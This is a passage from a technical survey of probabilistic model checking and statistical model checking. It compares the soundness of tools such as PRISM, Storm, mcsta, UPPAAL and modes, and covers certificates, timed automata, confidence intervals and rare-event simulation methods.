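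The first QComp accepted a relative error of one in a thousand and let the tools use plain value iteration. Because the correct answers were public, participants could have tuned α for each problem to get a result that was just accurate enough, so they agreed on a common value of 10^-6. This was a thousand times stricter than the required accuracy, but the machine example shows that such a margin does not guarantee that accuracy. The rules also put tools with sound but slower algorithms at a disadvantage, which Budde and colleagues describe as penalising them for correct results.

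The 2020 edition used 100 problems and the following tracks:

| Track | Largest relative error allowed | Required guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Exact fraction |
| Floating-point correct | 10^-14 | Exact apart from rounding |
| ε-correct | 10^-6 | Always within the error |
| Probably ε-correct | 0.05 | Within the error with probability 95% |
| Often ε-correct | 10^-3 | None |

The fourth track allows simulation. The last track also had a variant that gave each tool ten minutes to get as close as it could to the correct result, but the model checkers found exact results for almost every problem, which made the comparison pointless.

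Storm was the only participant in the first track and made no errors. In the floating-point track, mcsta returned nine wrong results, Storm with fixed settings seven, and Storm with automatic settings three. mcsta used a risky stopping rule, running value iteration until the numbers stopped changing altogether. In many models with loops, the numbers should in theory keep changing forever, but rounding makes small changes disappear. The approach was still competitive and solved several problems on which Storm ran out of time.

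Four tools entered the ε-correct track (mcsta, PET, PRISM and Storm), and the only wrong result came from Storm with fixed settings. The results of the two tracks differ partly because the floating-point track is stricter. An answer with ten correct digits would fail there but pass easily in the ε-correct track. But the difference also suggests that sound algorithms with ordinary rounding are reliable in practice at a precision of 10^-6. A few errors may have gone undetected, because the organisers did not have a reference value for every problem.

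The tools remained practical when using sound methods. Of the 43 problems in the ε-correct track that mcsta, PRISM and Storm all supported, mcsta solved 33 within the 30-minute limit, PRISM solved 36, and Storm, choosing its own settings, solved 42.

### Answers that come with a proof

Even with a sound algorithm and safe rounding, the model checker or a library it uses, such as a linear programming solver, may have a bug. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with certificates. The model checker returns extra data with its answer, and a much simpler program uses that data to check that the answer is right, regardless of how the model checker found it.

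The check for an upper bound is the one from optimistic value iteration. Suppose a tool claims that the highest crash probability in the corridor is at most 0.06. The checker inserts 0.06 into the Bellman equation once:

max(0.05 + 0.15 × 0.06, 0.10 × 0.06) = 0.059.

The value has not gone up, so the claim is true. In a larger model, the certificate contains one number for each state, and the checker does this calculation for every state with exact fractions.

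For a lower bound, the value must not go down. A claim of at least 0.058 passes because going fast gives 0.0587. But this check alone would accept false claims. If the robot can wait without changing state and a faulty tool claims a crash probability of at least 0.9, waiting gives exactly 0.9, so the claim passes. The certificate for a lower bound on a maximum must therefore also contain each state's distance to the target, counting only paths along actions that keep the claimed value from falling. Under the false claim, waiting is the only such action at the start, and it never leads to a crash, so no finite distance is valid and the checker rejects the claim. With 0.058, going fast is such an action and the distance is one step.

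Earlier proposals for certificates did not cover all MDPs, often because of end components. The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues cover every finite MDP, for minimum and maximum probabilities and expected rewards. They added certificates to Storm and wrote a separate checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The certificates helped them find bugs while they were writing the new code for Storm.

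They tested the approach on 447 problems, mostly from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates because rounding pushed some values slightly in the wrong direction. Safe rounding helped, and so did "smoothing", which moves each value only part of the way to its new value in each iteration. Together, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of the 447.

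Producing a certificate typically made exact policy iteration take at most twice as long and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long. Running the verified checker as well roughly doubled the time again for policy iteration, and some problems no longer finished within the limits. The checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and much of that time was spent reading the files. Storm usually produced certificates within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states but usually ran out of time above ten million.

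Kohlen and colleagues instead proved the solver itself correct. They described interval iteration mathematically in Isabelle/HOL and refined the description step by step into low-level code, proving that each step preserves correctness. The final code uses floating-point numbers with safe rounding. They then replaced mcsta's existing solver with it.

This verified program was about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, although verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. It used 20% more memory than the standard version. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the unverified solvers, which is some evidence that mcsta's existing interval iteration for probabilities was already sound in practice.

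The exercise also showed that errors can easily go unnoticed in published work. Kohlen and colleagues report a small omission in the pseudocode of the original paper on sound value iteration, which causes a problem in only one of the 78 models in the benchmark set. They also mention that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. Their verified solver handles only probabilities, so certificates are currently the stronger option for expected rewards. They proved that the solver's bounds are always valid, but not that the floating-point version reaches the requested precision, although it did in every test.

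Both projects leave part of the process unverified. Neither proves that the tool builds the right state space from the user's PRISM, JANI or Modest file, so a bug at that stage could lead to a certified answer about the wrong model. Kohlen and colleagues also rely on mcsta's ordinary code to merge end components and on a small amount of unverified code to convert the model's fractions to floating-point numbers.

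### What the default settings guarantee

The documented defaults of PRISM and Storm are not sound for reachability without a step limit or for expected rewards. The 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues treats plain value iteration, with a precision of 10^-6, as Storm's default for MDPs. Hartmanns describes the default algorithm of PRISM 4.7, current in 2021, as unsound, and it is worth checking the setting in later versions before relying on a result.

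Probabilities with a step limit, and any 0 or 1 that comes from the graph analysis, are reliable with the default settings. For everything else, PRISM users can select interval iteration and Storm users can add the option `--sound`. Both tools also offer exact arithmetic (`--exact` in Storm).

The sound option may add very little computing time. Volk and colleagues solved Orchard in 0.018 seconds with optimistic value iteration, compared with 0.015 seconds for the default. The default result was more accurate, differing from that of policy iteration by 0.000000008, while the optimistic result differed by 0.0000004. But a user could not have known that without a second method to compare against.

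## What can be computed when timing matters?

In the corridor model every attempt takes exactly one or three minutes, so a tool can treat time as a reward and add it up. Most real delays are less regular. A disk fails at an unpredictable moment, but if the engineer knows how often disks fail, the delay has a probability distribution and the model is a random process in continuous time. A message takes somewhere between one and two milliseconds, and if the engineer knows only that range, the delay is nondeterministic and the tool has to consider every value in it.

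### Random delays

A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) gives each transition a rate λ. If no other transition competes with it, the transition occurs within time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and its average delay is 1/λ.

For example, a system might have two identical units and work as long as one of them does. Each unit fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour, or once in 100 hours on average. While both are running, the first failure therefore comes at a rate of 0.02 per hour. A repair takes an hour on average.

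| From | To | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| both working | one working | 0.02 |
| one working | both working | 1 |
| one working | total failure | 0.01 |

With one unit left, the repair and the second failure are in a race. It lasts 1/1.01 = 0.99 hours on average, and the failure comes first with probability 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. If e₂ and e₁ are the expected times to total failure with two units and with one, then

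e₂ = 50 + e₁ and e₁ = 1/1.01 + (1/1.01) · e₂,

which gives e₁ = 5,100 and e₂ = 5,150 hours, about seven months. Without repairs it would be 150 hours. These are the same kind of equations as for a discrete-time chain, so the tools solve them with the same methods, and the earlier warnings about stopping rules apply here too.

CSL, the logic for CTMCs, can express three typical questions about the system:

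`P=? [ F<=100 "failed" ]`

`R{"time"}=? [ F "failed" ]`

`S=? [ "failed" ]`

The first is the probability of total failure within 100 hours, and the second is the expected time until total failure. The third is the long-run share of time the system spends in total failure. That share is 1 here because the system cannot recover from total failure in this model. If the crew can also repair a unit at rate 1 when both are down, the share is 1/5101, or about 1.7 hours a year.

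Kwiatkowska and colleagues give similar requirements from practice, such as a network availability of at least 98% or a mean time to failure of at least 200 hours. Safety standards often set "safety integrity levels", which limit the probability or rate of dangerous failures. Engineers usually choose a CTMC when the limit is a rate. Biologists use the same queries, for example to compute the probability that more than 10% of a population is infected within two weeks.

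### Why deadlines are only approximated

The expected time depends only on the average delays and on which competing transition occurs first at each step. The probability of failure within 100 hours depends on the whole distribution of the delays, and the standard way to compute it is uniformisation.

The tool imagines a random clock that ticks at least as fast as the fastest state changes, here 1.01 times an hour on average. At every tick the system either moves or stays where it is. From "both working" it moves with probability 0.02/1.01 = 0.0198. From "one working" it always moves, to "both working" with probability 0.9901 and to "total failure" with probability 0.0099. This is a discrete-time Markov chain, and k rounds of value iteration give the probability p(k) that it has failed within k ticks. The number of ticks in t hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean qt, where q is the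 tick rate, so

Pr(failed by t) = Σ e^(−qt) · (qt)^k / k! · p(k), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Over 100 hours, the mean number of ticks is 101. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the tool can stop at k = 160 because the omitted terms add up to at most the probability of more than 160 ticks, which is below one in ten million. The result is 0.019, compared with 0.40 without repairs.

This error bound is fixed before the calculation starts, unlike the stopping rule of plain value iteration. Budde and colleagues confirm that PRISM's uniformisation guarantees its error bound. Even with exact arithmetic, no tool can return an exact fraction here. For example, a single unit fails within 100 hours with probability 1 − 1/e, which is irrational. Storm can compute the 5,150 hours and the 1/5101 exactly, but it has no exact method for deadlines in continuous time.

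The amount of computation grows with the fastest rate in the model. If repairs took a second on average instead of an hour, 100 hours would contain about 360,000 ticks. Chemical reaction models often combine very fast and very slow reactions, so they take a lot of computation. Their molecule counts may also have no upper limit, which makes the state space infinite. The tool STAMINA leaves out states the system is unlikely to reach and returns lower and upper bounds that account for the omitted states.

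### What the exponential assumption costs

Exponential delays are memoryless, so a repair modelled this way is no more likely to finish in the next minute if it has already taken five hours than if it has just begun. This assumption may be reasonable for random faults in electronics, but it poorly describes wear, most repairs, and almost anything with a fixed duration.

How much the distribution of repair times matters depends on the question. If every repair takes exactly an hour, instead of an exponentially distributed time with the same average, the expected time to total failure falls from 5,150 hours to 5,125, or about half a percent. But if a contract requires every repair to finish within two hours, the one-hour repairs always meet the limit, while the exponential ones miss it 13.5% of the time.

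Phase-type distributions relax the assumption while keeping the model a CTMC. The modeller splits the repair into k phases in a row, each exponential with an average of 1/k hours. The average total stays at one hour and the spread shrinks:

| Phases | Standard deviation | Probability of exceeding two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 0.135 |
| 5 | 27 minutes | 0.029 |
| 10 | 19 minutes | 0.005 |

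Other arrangements of phases can approximate any distribution of positive delays as closely as the modeller likes. This adds states, because the model has to record the current phase. Three activities running at once with ten phases each have 1,000 combinations of phases. The rates also rise, so uniformisation needs more ticks. Nearly fixed delays need the most phases. A delay with a mean of one hour and a standard deviation of one minute would take 3,600. It is better to model such a delay with a clock.

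### Clocks, guards and invariants

Suppose a sender transmits a message over a network that loses one message in ten. Each attempt takes between 1 and 2 milliseconds, and the sender retries immediately after a loss. How likely is the message to arrive within 5 milliseconds?

A timed automaton has a finite set of locations and some clocks, which are real-valued variables that all advance at the same speed. This example needs only two locations, "sending" and "delivered". Clock x measures the time spent on the current attempt, and clock z measures the total time. A guard is a condition that must hold for a transition to happen. Here the guard x ≥ 1 allows the attempt to end once it has lasted 1 millisecond. An invariant limits how long the system may stay in a location, and here x ≤ 2 forces the attempt to end within 2 milliseconds. After a loss, the transition resets x to 0 and leaves z running.

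Clocks can take infinitely many values, so a tool cannot list the states one by one. The theory of timed automata solves this by grouping clock settings into regions. Two settings belong to the same region if each clock, and each difference between two clocks, has the same whole-number part in both settings and is a whole number in both or in neither. The tool ignores a clock's exact value once it exceeds the largest constant in the model. Every guard then gives the same result throughout a region, and the number of regions is finite.

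A region graph can be enormous. Norman, Parker and Sproston, in *Model Checking for Probabilistic Timed Automata*, cite a general upper bound that allows five billion regions per location with two clocks and a largest constant of 5. The actual number is far smaller, but region graphs are still mainly useful for proving that a problem is decidable.

UPPAAL and similar tools work with zones instead. A zone is a set of clock values described by simple inequalities, and it can cover many regions. In the example, the sender starts its second attempt in the zone x = 0, 1 ≤ z ≤ 2, its third in x = 0, 2 ≤ z ≤ 4, and its fourth in x = 0, 3 ≤ z ≤ 6. The tool follows the zones forward until it finds no new ones.

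An ordinary timed automaton has no probabilities, so the question about the deadline has a yes-or-no answer. Delivery within 5 milliseconds is not guaranteed, because the network might lose every message. If the network never lost two messages in a row, the tool could prove that delivery takes at most 4 milliseconds.

### Adding probabilities to clocks

A probabilistic timed automaton (PTA) adds probabilities to the transitions. When an attempt ends, the message arrives with probability 0.9 and is lost with probability 0.1. The length of each attempt is still nondeterministic, so there is a lowest and a highest probability of meeting the deadline. If every attempt takes 2 milliseconds, only two fit before the deadline, and the probability of delivery is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If every attempt takes 1 millisecond, five fit, and the probability is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999. The true probability lies between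 these values regardless of what determines the delays, as long as losses are independent of the delays.

Norman and colleagues exclude policies under which time stops advancing. Such a policy could avoid every deadline by taking infinitely many steps within a single millisecond, which no real system can do.

The simplest way to compute the two probabilities is the digital clocks method, which lets clocks take only whole-number values. The PTA then becomes an ordinary MDP, and the tool can work upwards from the smallest amount of time left:

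| Milliseconds left | Lowest probability of delivery | Highest probability of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |

An attempt could also take 1.37 milliseconds, but using only whole-number times loses no information because the extreme values occur at those times. This is only certain if every comparison includes its endpoint (x ≥ 1 rather than x > 1). If each attempt must take strictly more than 1 millisecond, four attempts of 1.2 milliseconds still fit into 5, so the highest probability is 0.9999. But digital clocks would allow only two attempts and return 0.99, because the only whole number above 1 and up to 2 is 2.

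The method also requires that the model never compares two clocks and that the property does not nest probability or reward queries. It becomes slow when the model has many clocks or large constants. With x up to 2 and z up to 5, there are at most a few dozen combinations of clock values, but with the same limits expressed in microseconds there are up to ten million.

### Abstraction with a game

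PRISM can also analyse PTAs with zones, which do not depend on the unit of time. However, a single zone can contain states with different chances of meeting a deadline. Suppose the deadline is 2 milliseconds and the network loses the first message, after which the elapsed time is between 1 and 2 milliseconds. A second attempt can still arrive in time only if the elapsed time is exactly 1 millisecond.

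The method that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker developed treats this uncertainty as a second player in a game. The first player makes the choices already in the model, and the second decides which situation in the zone is the real one. The highest probability of delivery is 0.99 if the second player helps and 0.9 if it obstructs, so the true value must lie between these bounds. PRISM then splits the zone into z = 1 and z > 1 and solves the game again, which brings both bounds to 0.99. The process always ends because zones can't be split more finely than the regions.

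Backwards reachability, a third method, starts from the target and works out which zones can lead to it. PRISM's *Real-time Models* lists what each engine accepts:

| Engine | Probabilities, with or without a deadline | Expected rewards | Strict comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| stochastic games | lowest and highest | no | yes |
| backwards reachability | highest only | no | yes |
| digital clocks | lowest and highest | yes | no |

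None of them accepts nested properties or long-run averages.

Norman and colleagues needed the game method for a protocol in which one party sends information to another and neither can later deny it. The sender spreads the message over a random number of steps and expects an acknowledgement after each one. A dishonest recipient tries to stop just after the last step, to keep the message without having acknowledged it. The sender's time limit for acknowledgements is modelled as a strict inequality, so the digital clocks method can't be used. They found with PRISM that if each step is the last with probability p, the recipient can cheat with probability at most p. A smaller p makes cheating harder but the protocol slower. The probability of cheating rises if the recipient has some chance of decoding the message before the time limit.

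### Timed models with costs

In a priced timed automaton, a quantity such as energy use builds up at a fixed rate in each location. Norman and colleagues used digital clocks to schedule an arithmetic calculation on two processors, the faster of which needs more power. The fastest schedule takes 12 picoseconds and uses 1.39 nanojoules, while the lowest-energy schedule takes 19 picoseconds and uses 1.32 nanojoules.

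In a second model, each task can randomly take a picosecond more or less than planned. The quickest schedule from the first model then takes 13.19 picoseconds on average, while the best policy for the second model, which adapts to delays as they occur, takes 12.23. The model has to draw each random duration while the task runs, not at its start, because otherwise the policy could base its decisions on delays that have not happened yet.

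The probability of reaching a target within a cost limit is harder to compute than the expected cost of reaching it. It is a routine query for an MDP, but Norman and colleagues report that for a PTA with prices the highest such probability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can compute it for every model. The tool Fortuna has a procedure for computing it, but the procedure may run forever.

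### Choices together with random delays

Markov automata combine CTMCs with MDPs. If both units of the earlier system have failed and differ in their repair times, a Markov automaton can leave open which one the crew repairs first. Computing the probability of ever reaching a target or an expected reward reduces to solving an MDP, which Storm can do exactly. Storm can also compute long-run averages exactly with linear programming.

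Deadlines are harder to analyse than in a CTMC because the best action may depend on the time left, which can take infinitely many values. Storm uses Unif+, an extension of uniformisation, to approximate the probability to a requested precision. The Modest Toolset's mcsta offers both Unif+ and an alternative method.

Stochastic timed automata allow clocks, choices and delays with any distribution. If each attempt in the transmission example is equally likely to take any time between 1 and 2 milliseconds, delivery within 5 milliseconds has a single probability, 0.9975. A model checker can bound this probability by dividing the distribution into pieces and treating the exact value within each piece as a choice. With two pieces, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, the bounds are 0.9945 and 0.9996. More pieces tighten the bounds but enlarge the model. mcsta can check stochastic timed automata,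 and *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* describes two tools, modes and FIG, that simulate models of this kind.

Hybrid models also contain quantities such as temperature or water level that follow differential equations. The tools UPPAAL and modes analyse these models by simulation. UPPAAL's exhaustive engine supports clocks that pause, but it may return "maybe" for models that use them, because its approximation allows behaviours that the model does not.

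The following table summarises the support. "Bounded" means that the tool can guarantee a maximum error or an interval.

| Model | Ever reaching a target | Meeting a deadline | Expected reward | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTMC | exact (Storm) | bounded (PRISM, Storm, mcsta) | exact (Storm) | exact (Storm) |
| Markov automaton | exact (Storm) | bounded (Storm, mcsta) | exact (Storm) | exact (Storm) |
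| Timed automaton | exact yes or no (UPPAAL) | exact yes or no (UPPAAL) | does not apply | does not apply |
| PTA | exact for some models (Storm, after conversion by the Modest Toolset), otherwise bounded (PRISM, mcsta) | as for reaching a target | as for reaching a target, with digital clocks | not supported by PRISM |
| Stochastic timed automaton | bounded (mcsta) or simulated (modes) | bounded (mcsta) or simulated (modes, UPPAAL) | bounded (mcsta) or simulated (modes, UPPAAL) | simulated (FIG) |
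| Hybrid model with differential equations | simulated (modes) | simulated (UPPAAL, modes) | simulated (UPPAAL, modes) | simulated over a limited time only |

### Four ways to read a UPPAAL model

UPPAAL's developers added statistical model checking (SMC) in 2011. The current main release, 5.0.0, came out in June 2023, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*. This version combines the exhaustive checker with three formerly separate branches: SMC, TIGA for games and Stratego for learning. According to UPPAAL's list of new features, the old Stratego branch is about to disappear, so new users should start with version 5.

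Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *UPPAAi*, explain that the same model can have four interpretations, which differ in how the tool resolves open choices. For the transmission example they would be:

| Engine | Length of an attempt | Loss | Result for the 5-millisecond deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| exhaustive | any value from 1 to 2 | always possible | not guaranteed |
| SMC | random, all values equally likely | probability 0.1 | estimate near 0.9975 |
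| TIGA | the controller chooses | an opponent chooses | no strategy guarantees it |
| Stratego | the controller chooses | probability 0.1 | learned strategy close to 0.99999 |

The SMC result should be treated with some caution because the engineer specified only a range, and the engine assumed that all values in it are equally likely. If each attempt takes 2 milliseconds, the probability is 0.99, and the message is late four times as often as estimated. UPPAAL 5 does not compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all possible delays, so PRISM or mcsta is the better choice for those. The UPPAAL PRO extension could compute the highest probability, but its development has ended.

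Stratego uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy, which is near-optimal at best. The user can first have TIGA compute a safe strategy and then restrict the learning to actions that this strategy permits. In one example by Dolog and colleagues, Stratego learned to control the outlet of a storm water pond. Most of the computing time went into solving the differential equation for the water level. Increasing the time step from 0.01 to 0.5 minutes reduced the learning time from about seven minutes to under two, with equally good results. A user has to check for each model whether a larger time step is accurate enough, because the confidence interval of a simulation covers only sampling error, not errors from the time step.

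As of December 2026, UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page offers 5.1.0-beta6 as the development version. Some newer functions are available only in separate builds. One build contains *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which computes safety restrictions, called shields, for hybrid models and passes them to Stratego. UPPAAL is free for academic use, but companies need a licence. PRISM and Storm are open source.

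Running more than one engine on the same system can reveal mistakes. Dolog and colleagues connected UPPAAL to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and had it model a network whose switches open and close their gates on a fixed schedule. Claude predicted that a certain clock error would cause missed deadlines with probability 1/64, or about 0.016. SMC estimated the probability at between 0.027 and 0.038. The exhaustive engine then found a second combination of clock errors that led to a miss, which raised the probability to 2/64, or about 0.031. In other cases, the exhaustive results exposed mistakes in the SMC version of the model.

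The result also depended on how clock errors were modeled. The schedule tolerated errors of up to two time units if each device's clock was off by a consistent amount. When every event could shift independently, the schedule missed deadlines in the model even with perfect clocks. In another variant, the safety gap before urgent messages was one time unit too short. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated runs missed a deadline as a result, but the exhaustive engine found a missed deadline in half a second.

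## What can simulation settle, and where does it fail?

Statistical model checking can estimate the robot's crash probability without solving any equations. For example, the simulator can run the policy "always fast" 18,445 times, drawing the result of each attempt at random, and count the crashes. Since the true probability is 0.0588, it will count about 1,085. The runs are independent and each one either satisfies the property or doesn't, so they are like flips of a biased coin, and the fraction that crash is an estimate of the crash probability.

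The usual sample size comes from a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. If

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

then the estimate from n runs is off by more than ε with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 after rounding up. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs as many runs as the corridor, although each run may take longer. More confidence is cheap: lowering δ to 0.001 raises n only to 38,005. More precision is expensive, because an ε of 0.001 takes 1.84 million runs.

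Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against Okamoto's bound because it requires too many runs. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. The worst case is a probability of 1/2, and the interval is much narrower near 0 or 1. For 1,085 crashes in 18,445 runs, the interval is about 0.055 to 0.062.

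A user who only needs a verdict can often stop much earlier with Wald's sequential probability ratio test. To check whether the crash probability is below 0.01, the user first chooses a margin, for example 0.005 on either side, within which either answer is acceptable. The tool starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 0.005/0.015 = 1/3 after each crash and by 0.995/0.985, or about 1.01, after each safe run. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, it accepts the requirement when the ratio reaches 19 and rejects it at 1/19. If no run crashes, it accepts after 292 runs. For the robot that always goes fast, the test rejects after about 60 runs on average.

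### Intervals that are wrong too often

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in at least 95% of analyses, whatever that value is. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, doesn't achieve this. Suppose each run of a system fails with probability 0.01 and the tool simulates 50 runs. There is a 60% chance that none fails, and the textbook formula then returns the interval [0, 0].

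Another common mistake is to recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Each interval may be valid for a number of runs fixed in advance, but this rule can stop the simulation when the results so far happen to vary unusually little, which makes the interval too narrow. Budde and colleagues tested the rule on expected rewards in 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis up to 5,000 times. On the worst problem, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time.

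A survey of default settings found that only two of ten tools used a sound method when the user asked for a probability with a given error. PRISM and UPPAAL were among the other eight. If the user fixed the number of runs beforehand, UPPAAL's default was sound, but PRISM's was still unsound. The simulator `modes` has since switched to Clopper–Pearson.

Expected rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities because one rare run can dominate the average. The emergency valve that jams in 1% of cases has an expected closing time of 9 seconds. In 100 simulated closings, there is a 37% chance that it never jams, and the estimate is then 1 second with no visible spread. No statistical method can rule out such an error without knowing how large a single result can be. If the property has a step limit, the tool can calculate this maximum by multiplying the number of steps by the highest reward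 per step. Without a step limit, a loop can make the total arbitrarily large. The number of states and the smallest transition probability still give a theoretical bound, but for one five-state chain it has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps.

modes therefore returns only a lower bound for such rewards. It sets the largest results to zero and averages the rest. With 18,445 runs and 95% confidence, it discards the top 1%, which for the valve removes nearly all the jams and leaves a bound of between 1 and 2 seconds. With a hundred times as many runs, it discards only 0.1% and the bound rises to about 8.2 seconds.

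### The price of a small relative error

An absolute error of 0.01 says nothing useful about a failure probability of 10^-9, since an estimate of 0 would already satisfy it. The user usually wants a relative error, for instance a result within 10% of the true value. With 95% confidence, plain simulation then needs about

n = 1.96² / (10^-9 × 0.1²) ≈ 4 × 10^11 runs,

because it has to see almost 400 failures before their frequency is that reliable. At a million runs per second, this takes more than four days. At ten thousand per second it takes over a year.

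QComp 2020 showed the effect of precision on ordinary problems too. Budde and colleagues give these counts for discrete-time and continuous-time Markov chains:

| Tool | Solved at 5% relative error | Solved at 0.1% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| modes | 27 | 19 |
| Storm, automatic settings | 32 | 33 |
| Storm, fixed settings | 25 | 26 |
| PRISM | 22 | 24 |
| mcsta | 17 | 15 |

With an allowed error of 5%, the simulator modes was much faster than the model checkers in most cases and needed only a few seconds for more than 20 of the problems. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes about 2,500 times as many runs, and modes fell behind both PRISM and Storm. The model checkers also had an advantage there because the rules let them use plain value iteration, which does not guarantee the accuracy of its result. The simulator did not use its rare-event methods in that competition.

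### Making rare events common

Suppose a system fails after nine faults in a row. Each fault leads to the next with probability 0.1, and otherwise the system recovers and the run ends. If the first fault also has probability 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the model and corrects the result afterwards. If the simulator raises each 0.1 to 0.9, about 39% of the runs end in failure. It weights each of these runs by (0.1/0.9)⁹, or 2.58 × 10^-9, the ratio of the run's probability in the original model to its probability in the changed one. The average over all runs is still 10^-9, and about 600 runs bring the relative error down to 10%. But someone has to choose the new probabilities well. If they make one route to failure more likely but not another, the simulator may never sample the second route, and the confidence interval won't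 show that it is missing.

Importance splitting does not change the probabilities but restarts promising runs. The simulator divides the path to failure into levels, here the number of faults so far. In the Fixed Effort version, it starts a fixed number of runs at the first level and records the states in which runs reach the second. It then starts the same number of runs from those states and repeats the process at each level. The product of the nine success rates estimates the failure probability. Each rate is near 0.1 and easy to measure, so around 31,000 short runs per level, or 280,000 in total, are enough for a 10% error. RESTART, the other main version, splits a run into copies when it climbs a level and merges them when they fall back.

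Splitting depends on the importance function, which measures how close a state is to failure. Tools can derive one automatically by counting the fewest transitions needed to reach the target from each state. They must also set the number of levels. Most runs die out before reaching the target if there are too few levels, and the simulator wastes time on copies if there are too many.

### Five tools on ten rare events

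*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* compares five tools on ten properties with probabilities from about 10^-4 down to 10^-14. Each tool ran for 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes. DFTRES uses importance sampling and specialises in fault trees, which describe how component failures combine into a system failure. FIG, modes and StormDFTRES use splitting. Unlike a conventional simulator, RAGTIMER collects paths to the rare event and has a model checker compute their combined probability, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the event's probability.

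Four of the properties concern the same model of three connected queues. One of them is the first property below without its time limit, and the tools gave nearly the same results for it. The results for the other three after 30 minutes were:

| Property of the second queue | True value | DFTRES | FIG | modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overflows within 565 time units and before it empties | 9.23 × 10^-10 | 9.2 × 10^-10 ± 3 × 10^-14 | 9.2 × 10^-10 ± 2 × 10^-11 | 9.3 × 10^-10 ± 1 × 10^-11 |
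| overflows within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-8 ± 5 × 10^-9 | 9.1 × 10^-8 ± 2 × 10^-8 | 9.1 × 10^-8 ± 3 × 10^-9 |
| long-run share of time in overflow | 5.64 × 10^-11 | failed | 5.5 × 10^-11 ± 2 × 10^-12 | no result |

DFTRES was by far the most precise tool on the first property but was wrong on the second. After five minutes its interval for the second was 8.6 × 10^-9 ± 1 × 10^-9, about a tenth of the true value. The interval is narrow, so a user who saw only this output would have had no reason to doubt it. The estimate is probably wrong because DFTRES's method suits events that a few unlikely steps can bring about, whereas this queue can empty and refill many times before the deadline.

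On a network of seven queues, FIG and modes both gave estimates close to the probability of about 7.6 × 10^-15, which is too small for plain simulation to measure. But neither tool found a useful importance function for the fault trees, where a few failures are enough to bring the system down. Both did best there with plain simulation, because the probabilities, 2.2 × 10^-4 and 10^-5, were still large enough for it to estimate.

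RAGTIMER's lower bound almost reached the true probability on a chemical system with two reactions. On a system with six reactions and a true probability of 1.7 × 10^-7, its bound was 2.8 × 10^-18, which is correct but useless because it is 60 billion times too low. On a third system, the bound was 2.3 × 10^-28, while the reference value, itself an approximation, was about 1.2 × 10^-6. The estimates from modes for this system rose from 1.5 × 10^-6 to 1.7 × 10^-6 as the running time increased, so even its longest run did not agree with the reference.

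These results probably overstate the tools' accuracy. Participants could submit a custom command for each property as well as a default, and when the two outcomes differed by more than 15%, the organisers reported the one closer to the true value. A user with a new model can't choose that way because they don't know the true value. Running two tools with different methods is safer, as is using an exhaustive model checker if the model is small enough, because rare events don't make exhaustive analysis harder.

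### Rare timing

Splitting also works poorly when an event depends on an unusual combination of delays. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a backup battery and a mains connection. The system fails only if the battery breaks down before the mains, and the quickest way to failure requires the battery to break down twice in close to the minimum time while the mains lasts for nearly the maximum. An importance function based only on which components are working can't distinguish states where this is still possible from states where it isn't. The paper's method also uses the timers to rate a state. It works backwards from the failure with sets of timer values, similar to the zones that UPPAAL uses.

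A run still has to draw the right delays to get a high rating. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, 2026) therefore let the simulator redraw the remaining delays during a run, given how long each timer has already run. They also abandon runs that can no longer reach the target before the deadline. Both changes improved the estimates, but the hardest of their three models, with a failure probability of about 2.2 × 10^-8, remained difficult. After 20 minutes, one of the time-sensitive variants without redrawing had a median relative error of 47%, and only about 6 in 100,000 of its runs reached the failure. These methods do not yet have theoretical performance guarantees.

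### Runs that might never end

A simulator can check "crash within 100 steps" by stopping after 100 steps. To check "ever crash", it must detect when a crash has become impossible. This is easy in the corridor because "done" leads only to itself. In general, a run may enter a large group of states that it can never leave. Detecting this can require storing every state visited, which loses the low memory use that makes simulation attractive. Many tools avoid the problem by requiring a step or time limit, while modes relies on final states being single states like "done", as they are in most verification models.

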